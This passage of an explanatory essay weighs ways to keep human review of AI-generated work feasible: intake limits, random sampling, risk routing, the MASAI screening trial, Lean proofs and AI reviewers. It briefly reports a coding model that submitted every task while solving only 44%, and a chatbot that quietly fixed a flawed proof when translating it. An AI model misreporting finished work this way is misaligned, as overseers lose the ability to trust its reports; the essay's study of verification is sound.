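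The proof covers the reviewers' hours but not how well they use them. Naito counts a submission as complete only after a review at the required depth, but someone has to enforce that. With 1,040 hours of work waiting, managers may press reviewers to hurry, and reviewers who skim could clear the backlog without exceeding the cap.

Delay can also do as much harm as a poor review. Dietterich says the large number of weak papers sent to arXiv has already delayed good ones by days or weeks, and Xataka reports that some researchers wonder whether it makes sense to wait months. Naito would give every patent application its legal date when it arrives, so an inventor who waits wouldn't lose priority to a rival who files later. This doesn't help someone who needs an urgent court order, so Naito would let certain types of case skip the queue.

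### Submissions above the limit

A fixed limit would shut out a legitimate inventor whose invention needs 80 pages, so the third part of the proposal lets people exceed the limit by giving up time. Naito rejects charging a fee because one high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other applicants. The time requirement also has to apply to each submission separately, as otherwise someone could meet it once and send thousands.

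Naito gives the example of an office where the applicant shows identification, waits, shows it again and receives a code that admits one submission to the queue. The wait is a basic period multiplied by S/S₀, where S is the application's score and S₀ is the highest score the institution accepts without a wait. With a basic period of two hours and a threshold of 2, the application that scored 8 would require an eight-hour wait, which the applicant could split across several visits.

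A required wait would deter people who submit in bulk and expect little from each submission. If the wait is four hours and the applicant's time is worth 30 an hour, waiting costs 120, so someone who expects to gain 50 from the submission will give up. Someone who expects to gain 10,000 won't. To deter that person at a score of twice the threshold, the basic period would have to be more than 166 hours.

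Waiting is also much harder on some people than others. A company can pay somebody to sit in the office, while an inventor who has a disability or lives far away may be unable to get there. A person on low pay may lose a day's wages. Naito suggests exemptions for hardship, a maximum wait, and quotas or lotteries where the necessary wait would be unreasonable. Naito describes the waiting office only to show that the requirements can all be met together, and doesn't recommend using it. Even so, it is hard to think of a version that would restrain well-funded applicants without also burdening people who have a good reason to submit something long.

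### A simulated gain of three years

Naito's simulation included a limit on submissions combined with the score. It drew 100,000 sets of inputs at random from assumed ranges. In the median run, an institution that relied on hiring alone ran out of capacity in year five.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Share of capacity in use at the start | 10–50% |
| Yearly growth in the number of submissions | 10–27% |
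| Yearly growth in the time each one takes | 10–40% |
| Capacity added each year by hiring alone | 10–20% of the starting level |
| Capacity added each year under the full scheme | 2–8% of the starting level |
| Load that the score removes at first | 50–95% |
| Time until the score stops working | 5–50 years |
| Highest number of submissions under the limit | twice the starting number |

With the full scheme, the institution ran out of capacity in year eight of the median run, and the median gain was three years. Capacity lasted longer with the scheme in 91% of the draws. No institution has used the score, and nobody knows how much load it would remove, so the 91% is not the scheme's chance of success.

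The full scheme's advantage over hiring depends mainly on how long the score keeps working. If the score's effect disappears within about six years, the scheme outlasts hiring in fewer than half of the draws, however strong the effect was at first. If the score removes half of the load at first but stops working after five years, the scheme does better than hiring in 20% of draws and worse in 31%, because running it leaves less money for new reviewers. Naito thinks applicants may learn to beat the score within a year or two.

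Without the score, the limit on submissions helps little in the main simulation, partly because it takes effect late. If submissions grow by 18.5% a year, the middle of the assumed range, they take about four years to double and reach the limit. By then a typical institution has only about a year left. The limit helps more when submissions grow by 50–100% a year. It then outlasts hiring alone in about 80% of the draws, with a median gain of three years, provided that running it takes nothing away from hiring. If the time per submission doesn't grow, the limit keeps the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

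These results assume that a limit on each person will stop total submissions from growing once they have doubled, but a limit like arXiv's can't guarantee that. To get the simulated benefit, an institution would also have to cap the total and decide whom to turn away once the cap is reached.

Naito recommends starting with limits per person and a cap on review time, and adding the score only if people respond with longer submissions. Once people learn to keep their scores low, the institution should drop the score and spend the money on reviewers.

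## Checking a sample, or only the riskiest cases

An organisation that can't limit how much output it receives can still review a few items properly. A random sample lets it estimate how many errors the whole batch contains. Reviewing the items most likely to be wrong stops more errors, but the organisation learns less about the rest.

### What 300 clean letters prove

Suppose a firm has generated 10,000 letters. Its reviewers check 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. If a share p of all the letters contains an error, the chance that n randomly chosen letters are all sound is

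(1 − p)ⁿ.

The firm wants to know how high p could be despite the clean sample. By convention, it rules out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The borderline case is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the firm checks a sample of 300 letters and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%.

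If each letter takes 47 minutes, like the documents in the earlier example, five reviewers need about eight working days for the sample and 261 for the whole batch. The formula does not include batch size, so 300 letters would support the same conclusion about a batch of 100,000, with no increase in review time.

However, an error rate just under 1% still permits about 100 bad letters in the batch of 10,000. If the firm can tolerate only one error in 10,000, the rule requires a clean sample of 30,000, three times as many letters as there are. The rule overstates the sample needed here because it assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample. By an exact calculation, the reviewers would still have to check 9,500 letters to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one if the batch contained only one.

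The rule also assumes that reviewers find every error in the letters they check. If they find only a fraction d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). It rises to 1.25% if they find 80% of errors and to 2% if they find half.

Manufacturers use samples like this to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, a method called *acceptance sampling*. Each sampling plan sets the sample size and the number of errors allowed in the sample. The table compares two plans that are equally likely to reject a batch with 1% errors.

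| Error rate in the batch | Chance of passing: 300 checked, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 475 checked, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

The smaller sample rejects about a quarter of very good batches. When a batch fails, somebody has to check the remaining letters or produce them again, and a firm that hasn't set aside time for this will be tempted to send the letters anyway.

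### When a sample is enough

Sampling suits large numbers of similar items whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. An online shop with 10,000 generated product descriptions can tolerate 100 mistakes because it can correct each one when a customer complains, but a hospital could not accept 100 wrong drug doses.

Errors may also be concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 letters concern a customer who has died, and half of those are wrong. That is 100 errors, or 1% of the batch. A sample of 300 would include only six of these letters on average, and about 5% of the time it would still contain no errors. The firm can avoid this by sampling each type of letter separately, but each sample must then be reasonably large.

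A sample also describes only the system that produced it. If the supplier changes the model, or the firm changes the instructions it gives the model or starts writing to different customers, last month's 300 clean letters are weak evidence about this month's. If the system changes faster than the firm can collect a sample, the firm will never have a current estimate.

### How lawyers test the documents they set aside

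Lawyers in American civil cases have had to defend sampling in court. During *discovery*, each side must hand over *responsive* documents, meaning those that fall within the other side's requests. A large company may hold millions of documents, which its lawyers narrow down with keywords or with *technology-assisted review* (TAR), in which software predicts which documents are responsive. The documents they exclude form the *null set*. Lawyers read a random sample of the null set to estimate *elusion*, the share of the set that is responsive.

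In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug company had to do this after a keyword search. The company objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it, and the judge found the sample reasonable and proportionate. The plaintiffs had asked for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The standard formula, which assumes the least favourable case of a 50% rate, gives

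n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 2,401 documents.

The company would have to hand over any responsive documents in the sample and discuss with the plaintiffs whether to change the search terms. One missed document could therefore lead the lawyers to others like it.

A more precise estimate requires a larger sample, so the parties often argue about how precise it should be. According to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* wanted 98% confidence and a two-point margin, while the defendants proposed 95% and five points. By the same formula, the plaintiffs' terms require a sample of about 3,400 documents and the defendants' terms require 385. The two sides also disagreed about whether to measure elusion or *recall*, the lawyers' equivalent of the detection rate, which is the share of all responsive documents that the review found.

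Elusion can be low even when recall is poor, if responsive documents are scarce. For the price-fixing case *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, Gilbert (2018) ordered a validation procedure that measures both. A lawyer who knows the case reads 3,000 documents drawn from three groups, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone labelled it before. The sample sizes below are Gilbert's, and the other figures are invented.

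| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responsive | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Labelled non-responsive by a person | 30,000 | 500 | 10 | 600 |
| Excluded by the software | 150,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 3,000 |

The review found 18,000 of an estimated 21,600 responsive documents and missed the other 3,600, so recall is 83%. Of the documents the software excluded, 2% are responsive, a rate called elusion. If the review had found only 4,500 responsive documents and missed the same 3,600, elusion would still be 2% but recall would be 56%.

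Gilbert's order treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though the number and importance of the missed documents also count. It applies the same kind of test when people have read every document, so it doesn't assume that they made no mistakes. Courts can accept missing a fifth or more of the responsive documents because the law requires only a reasonable search, and many of the missing documents repeat what the others contain. Missing that share of wrongly refused insurance claims would be hard to defend. Even in a lawsuit, one missed email can matter more than a thousand others, and a sample of 2,000 documents from 150,000 has only a 1.3% chance of including it.

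### Generative AI in discovery

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn used a tool built on a large language model to decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive, and people checked samples from each category. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rates and the number of human reviewers. The judge refused the request in an order signed on 30 June 2026. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that a party must identify a specific deficiency before it can examine an opponent's review, and that the number of documents alone does not count as one.

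Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use, and the order does not bind other courts. The judge ruled without requiring any accuracy figures, so the decision is not evidence that the tool was accurate. It leaves plaintiffs to point to a gap in a production without seeing what is missing, because only LinkedIn can sample its null set.

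Other orders have required more. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the court wanted the parties' agreement on electronic documents to "meaningfully address validation procedures", according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*. In a 2025 case described in JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, the court let Uber audit samples of decisions by the plaintiffs' lawyers about what was responsive.

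The strictest arrangement was agreed in a lawsuit that authors brought against Cerebras, an AI chip company, over books they say it used to train its language models. Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* describes the terms both sides accepted in July 2026. Anyone who uses AI to select documents must sample those it excludes, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and report both recall and elusion. If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must meet and take corrective measures. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) confirms the 3% limit, which would permit 4,500 missed documents among 150,000 excluded ones.

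Twigger, who has practised for about 30 years, considers these numbers demanding and says she would not have agreed to the protocol. The parties must also disclose every change to their prompts within three business days. Twigger wonders whether they must also record each update to the tool, since suppliers release updates so often. The parties probably should, to keep the sample valid.

### Fitting a risk threshold to capacity

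A random sample spends most of the reviewers' time on documents without errors. If 10 of the day's 200 documents contain an error, 31 chosen at random should include one or two of them. *Risk routing* scores each document by how likely it is to be wrong, or how much harm an error would do, and sends those that score above a threshold to full review.

The firm sets the threshold according to how many documents its reviewers can check. Five reviewers should plan for about 31 of the 200 documents each day, or 15.5%. The firm ranks several weeks of past documents by score and sets the threshold at the score that 15.5% of them exceeded.

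Suppose that 7 of the 10 errors are in the 31 documents above the threshold, and that reviewers catch 80% of what they see. The detection rate for the whole day's output is then

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%,

compared with 0.155 × 0.8, or about 12%, for a random choice of 31. Reviewers may also do slightly better on the escalated documents because errors are less rare among them. But however carefully they work, they can't catch more than 70% of the errors, because the other three never reach them.

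A threshold that fits capacity may still be too high for safety. If volume doubles, only the top 7.75% of documents get a review, and some with scores that would have triggered a review last month now go out unread. The firm therefore needs a second threshold based on harm. For the letters in the earlier example, a review was worthwhile, counting the effects on everyone, whenever the chance of an error exceeded 0.5%. If 60 documents a day exceed that level and the reviewers can check 31, the firm is short of capacity, and raising the threshold only hides the shortage. This comparison works only if the scores are reliable as probabilities, meaning that about one in a hundred documents scored at 1% contains an error.

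Some firms may prefer to give low-risk documents a quick look. With the same spare capacity, the five reviewers could check 19 documents fully and spend three minutes on each of the other 181. But a reviewer can read only about 700 of a document's 4,000 words in three minutes, so most of these reviews would be little more than a formality.

### When the score is confidently wrong

Suppose the AI tool writes a letter that relies on a contract clause that does not exist. The letter reads like thousands of correct ones, so the scoring model puts its risk at 0.1%. Lowering the review threshold a little won't get the letter checked, because it ranks near the bottom. Such an error is most likely to go unchecked when the scoring model resembles the one that wrote the letter and misses the same kinds of errors.

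If reviewers read only the documents that a model scores as high-risk, the firm can't tell from its own records whether the model misses errors. Every error the reviewers find has a high score, so the model appears to catch them all. If the firm retrains the model on those reviews, the model won't learn anything about the errors it missed.

To find errors that the risk score misses, reviewers have to read some low-scoring documents. The team could check the 28 riskiest documents each day and three chosen at random from the other 172. After 100 working days, it would have checked 300 low-scoring documents. If none had errors, the rule of three would put the error rate among low-scoring documents below 1%. About 17,200 of them would have passed through in that time, so there could still be about 170 errors, but the firm would have an upper limit based on evidence.

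### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for risk routing comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or reading with AI support. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis.

The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44.2% fall in reading workload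 that the trial reported.

Radiologists in the full trial found 29% more cancers with AI support than without it (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Among the first 80,033 women, they called back 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the results of all three analyses.

A screening programme could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore counted *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

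| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, total | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
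| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than normal. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the interval includes zero difference, so the trial did not establish that AI support lowers the rate. The differences in tumour size and type are also only descriptive.

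The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening might have found many of the additional cancers anyway, and some might be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Sánchez notes that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

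The trial shows that this combination of routing and marked images saved a lot of reading without a large increase in missed cancers. It can't separate the effects of the two, so a clinic that introduced the routing without the marks might do worse. It also doesn't cover later versions of the software. When researchers applied two versions to past Norwegian examinations, the older one gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers. Some of the others may have been invisible at the time, but examinations that score below 10 still need a reader.

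### Fields where the truth never arrives

MASAI's researchers followed every woman for two years and could count the cancers each method had missed, because undetected cancers often cause symptoms later. This evidence did not depend on anyone admitting a mistake. Most office decisions produce no similar evidence of errors. Rejecting an applicant prevents an employer from seeing how that person would have done the job. A lender learns which approved borrowers default, but refusing a loan prevents it from learning whether the applicant would have repaid.

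A firm that copied the trial's routing rule could easily measure the reduction in work, which was 44% in the trial, but it would have no equivalent of the trial's figures for interval cancers. Complaints are a poor substitute, because many people don't know that a decision was wrong or give up before challenging it. The firm could instead ask experts to review a random sample of high- and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores, much as Gilbert ordered for documents. But experts miss errors too, and some questions, such as whether an applicant would have been good at a job, can't be settled by reading the file more carefully.

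Offices that route work by risk score also tend to remove more human review than the trial did. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a low score reduced the number of readers from two to one. A firm that releases low-scoring letters unread has no one checking them, and MASAI provides no evidence that skipping human review entirely is safe, even in breast screening.

### People whose cases nobody checked

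A benefits office can learn from a random sample that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong, but that doesn't help the person who received one of the wrong ones. Random sampling is arguably fair because everyone has the same chance of a review, but with 300 reviews among 10,000 people, that chance is 3% whether or not the decision was correct. If the office reviews only the riskiest cases, the chances are unequal, and people whose wrong decisions get a low risk score have no chance of a review unless the office also takes a random sample.

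The office should tell people whose cases were not sampled that nobody examined their case, give them reasons for the decision that they can dispute, and provide a substantive review if they ask for one. In Britain, the regulator does not accept occasional spot checks as human involvement, so a significant decision outside the sample may still legally count as solely automated.

The office has to plan time for these reviews as well, or it won't be able to provide the ones it has promised. If 2% of the 9,700 people outside the sample ask for a review, and each review takes 47 minutes, the five reviewers need about five more working days.

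An office that checks only some of its decisions can't rely on requests for review to find the remaining errors, because people often don't know that something is wrong. When a reviewer finds an error in the sample, the office should look for its cause and then search the unchecked cases for other errors with the same cause. If a decision used an out-of-date income limit, for example, the office can find everyone whose income falls between the old limit and the new one, and correct their decisions without waiting for them to complain. Where the harm can't be undone, as with an eviction or a missed operation, a person needs to review the case before the decision takes effect.

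## Using automatic checks to extend human review

The main objection to limiting or sampling what people review is that machines could do the checking. Naito accepts this for some fields, where a machine can establish that an output is correct and volume can therefore exceed what people could review. In other fields, whether the objection holds depends on how much work the automatic check leaves for a person. A test or a look-up gives a definite answer to a narrow question. A formal proof establishes a whole theorem, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. An AI reviewer can assess almost anything, but its assessment may be wrong.

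### Tests and look-ups

A *deterministic* check gives the same answer every time it runs on the same input. Examples include testing a program, adding up a column of figures and looking up a cited article in a database. These checks cost very little to run, and they don't become less reliable over long runs or when errors are rare. A search of a legal database before the judge signed the order would have exposed the invented cases in *Shahid*.

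Tests are also a much better guide than an AI system's own report that it has finished. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models. One model submitted work every time but had solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an independent check.

However, passing an automatic check shows only that the output has the property tested. A look-up can show that a cited article exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect was in a program that had passed its automatic checks.

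The time saved depends on how much of a review software can handle. Suppose it can settle four of the ten claims in each of the firm's documents because they are sums or citations. A review then takes 35 minutes instead of 47, and the five reviewers can check 51 documents a day instead of 38. Even if software could settle all ten claims, reading would still take about 17 minutes per document, so the team could review only a little over half of the 200 documents that arrive.

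Jarmak recommends giving each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it, so that people spend their time on what software can't check. Each check's result should also stay attached to the exact version tested, because a pass is no evidence about text added later.

### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, however long or obscure the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof eventually ran to more than 500 pages and passed a formal check only in November 2026.

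Translating a proof into Lean used to take specialists a long time. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company said it could do it in 30 hours.

Lean can't check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about a series of random steps. An early Lean version assumed both that the size of each step was known before the step happened and that its expected size, given what was known, was zero. Together, these assumptions force every step to be zero, so although the proof was valid, the theorem applied only to a process that never moves.

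Such mismatches are fairly common. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 494 machine-written statements with their source papers and found that 21 statements (4%) did not match, although Lean had accepted every proof. People make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers. People translated and reviewed the theorems by hand, but AI models then found translation mistakes for 11 of the papers.

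The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot produced a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the written argument was sound.

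Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger estimate can't rely on Lean for it.

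Software can help find some gaps. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that Lean code can compile even when its main theorem depends on an unfinished step, marked with the word "sorry". A program can find every such marker, but deciding whether a Lean statement matches the paper it formalizes takes judgement.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. A human referee can easily take longer than that to review a single paper.

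Roughly 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's description of the collection, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counted differently. If the 42% refers to the 372 families, about 216 main results have no formal proof, and somebody has to check the whole argument for each.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

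Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (10 October 2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The statements have since been partly checked. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families, 19 of which were labelled as having their main result formalised. It judged several of the formal statements faithful, but its entries don't mean that anyone compiled the code. Qiu and colleagues mention a manuscript whose Lean version leaves out the requirement that the object it studies be two-dimensional. OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges the omission.

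Seven weeks after the release, there seems to be no published count of how many results mathematicians have independently confirmed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that one of the proofs, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, has simplified his own work. But nobody had finished checking it by late November, and Kim doesn't know whether anyone understands it (Financial Times, relayed in 72news.ru's *FT*, 2026). Relying on that proof creates verification debt by Celik and Al-Hashimi's definition.

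A later OpenAI result shows how much time a formal proof can save. On 26 October the company announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. About two weeks later, five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

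The physicists could rely on Lean to check the logic, but they still had to judge what the result means. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, disputes that the result solves half of the official prize problem. It also objects to OpenAI describing some accompanying material as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because that material has no Higgs field, an essential part of the model.

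Confirming what a formal theorem says can take far less reading than checking its proof. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem about Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, that depends on 227 pieces of Lean code. A tool picked out the 14 that a person needs to read to confirm what the theorem says. Most office work can't benefit in this way because axioms don't determine the right decision, such as whether a customer should lose an instalment plan after two missed payments.

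### How well AI reviewers do

A language model can offer an opinion on questions that no look-up or proof can settle, such as whether a policy is unfair. Many people already rely on such opinions. He and colleagues studied a company where AI tools reviewed most of the recent pull requests, and Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated.

Qiu and colleagues tested how well six models could judge whether a Lean statement matches its source, using 197 cases from real projects, 110 of which were mismatches. Each model received either a short instruction or a longer one that asked for a structured comparison. The table covers three of the models, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published results.

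| Model | Instruction | Mismatches missed | Correct statements wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Short | 19% | 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Structured | 7% | 46% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Short | 45% | 10% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Structured | 24% | 15% |
| Jev 1.14 | Short | 52% | 13% |
| Jev 1.14 | Structured | 18% | 51% |

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 statements are wrong, about the rate in *Paper2Lean*, and the checkers' error rates in the table still apply. With the short instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol would find 32 of the wrong statements and reject about 134 correct ones, leaving people 166 to check instead of 1,000. With the structured instruction, it would find 37 but reject about 440 correct ones, so people would have to check more than 300 additional statements to find five more errors.

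Even these detection rates may be too high. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, judged each case first, and a person decided only the cases where it was unsure. If Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both overlook the same mismatch, the benchmark counts Sol as correct.

A model can also give a wrong reason for a correct verdict. With the structured instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected 101 statements, but Astra judged that only 92 of its explanations matched the known problem. In one of the others, the model explicitly ruled out the real mismatch and cited a different problem, so a reviewer who followed the explanation would have looked in the wrong place.

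Agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of how well an automatic check detects bad items. In an example from Jarmak, two reviewers check the same 100 items. Both approve 85, both reject 5, and each rejects 5 that the other approves. They agree on 90% of the items, yet each approves half of the items the other rejects. If one reviewer is a careful person and the other is an AI tool, the tool has missed half of what the person found.

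A random sample may contain too few errors to measure the detection rate. If 20 of 1,000 outputs have errors, a sample of 100 will include about two of them, and a single miss will change the measured rate by 50 percentage points. A firm needs a test set with many more known errors, which it can create by planting errors in outputs.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

A firm might add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 20% of errors and the misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. But if an error that fools one is more likely to fool the other, the share is higher. With q as the share each one misses and ρ (rho) as the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

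q² + ρ × q × (1 − q).

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. Out of 1,000 errors, 120 would get past both reviewers, instead of 40 if their misses were independent. If the first reviewer misses an error, the second has a 60% chance of missing it too.

Two reviewers that come from the same company or learned from similar text may miss the same errors, which is why Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to check AI. Reviewers can also miss the same errors because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the errors are hard, and two reviewers catch every easy error but each independently miss 40% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors, and both miss the same 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all errors.

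A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20% of errors, adding a second that independently misses 30% leaves 6% undetected. Adding one that misses only 20% leaves 12% undetected if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's.

The same applies when the second reviewer is a person, who may also check less carefully after seeing that the AI approved. If each originally missed 20% of errors and the person now misses 50%, together they miss 10% if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, which is still better than the 20% the person would have missed alone. They miss more if they tend to overlook the same errors. If the person approves whatever the AI approved, the pair does no better than the AI alone.

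The 0.5 is an illustration, and there seems to be little direct evidence of the true figure for this kind of work. Qiu and colleagues report how many mismatches each model missed, but not whether the models missed the same ones. In the audit of the *Annals* theorems, the models found mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, so people and AI don't miss all the same mistakes. The audit can't show how many both missed. A firm could measure this by giving human and AI reviewers the same planted errors and counting those that neither finds.

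### Does refusing AI help guarantee overload?

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* calls keeping AI out of review altogether "a strategy for certain defeat". It acknowledges the risks of confidentiality breaches and hidden bias, but argues that claims will keep multiplying while human capacity to check them stays the same. As the workload grows, reviewers check a smaller share of claims and judge the rest by how they look, so authors gain more from polishing their papers.

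Suppose an hour of research adds at most 3 points to a paper's score, while an hour of polishing adds 4 points if nobody checks the paper and none if somebody does. At a pressure of two, reviewers check half of the papers, so polishing adds 2 points on average and some research is still worthwhile. At a pressure of five, they check only a fifth. Polishing then adds 3.2 points on average, which is more than research can add, so an author who cares only about the score does no research.

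"Certain" is too strong, because the argument holds only if claims compound while reviewing capacity stays fixed. Conferences that require authors to review have shown that capacity can grow too, and limiting intake lowers the pressure without any AI. The model is also simplified, and nobody seems to have tested it on real reviews. The argument is more convincing as a warning about what happens if claims multiply and institutions do nothing.

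The paper proposes using AI to produce evidence that people can inspect, not to make the decisions. If a paper under review claims a 0.5% improvement in image recognition, for example, the AI would repeat the experiment from different random starting points and report how much the result varied. An AI system trained to predict human scores would learn the shortcuts that overloaded reviewers take, and the paper cites research in which automatic review generators were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning.

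In response to proposals for AI checking, Naito argues that a probabilistic checker also needs to be checked. If a person approves a document because an unverified AI system approved it, they are signing off on something nobody has reviewed.

This objection is strong against relying on an AI reviewer's verdict, but weaker against evidence that a person can inspect, such as the record of a repeated experiment. A firm can also verify a checker without repeating all its work. If an AI reviewer finds 240 of 300 planted errors, it detects about 80% of errors of that kind, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The firm can then estimate how many errors get through, at least until the supplier changes the model. However accurate the AI reviewer is, the firm still can't name a person who examined a particular letter, so that letter remains an unowned decision.

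### Making each human check shorter

The way output is presented affects how long it takes to review. In the earlier example, each claim takes three minutes to check, and reviewers may spend much of that time finding the right passage in a source. If the drafting tool linked every claim to the exact passage and this cut the check to one minute, a review would take 27 minutes and the team could handle 66 documents a day. The link has to lead to the original source, because a quotation supplied by the tool could be as wrong as the claim.

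A tool can help reviewers check choices that have no source by stating them as assumptions. The tool that drafted the water company's policy could have listed, at the top of the draft, every number that wasn't in the manager's instructions. Even a reviewer with nine minutes could then have seen "two missed payments" and asked the manager about it.

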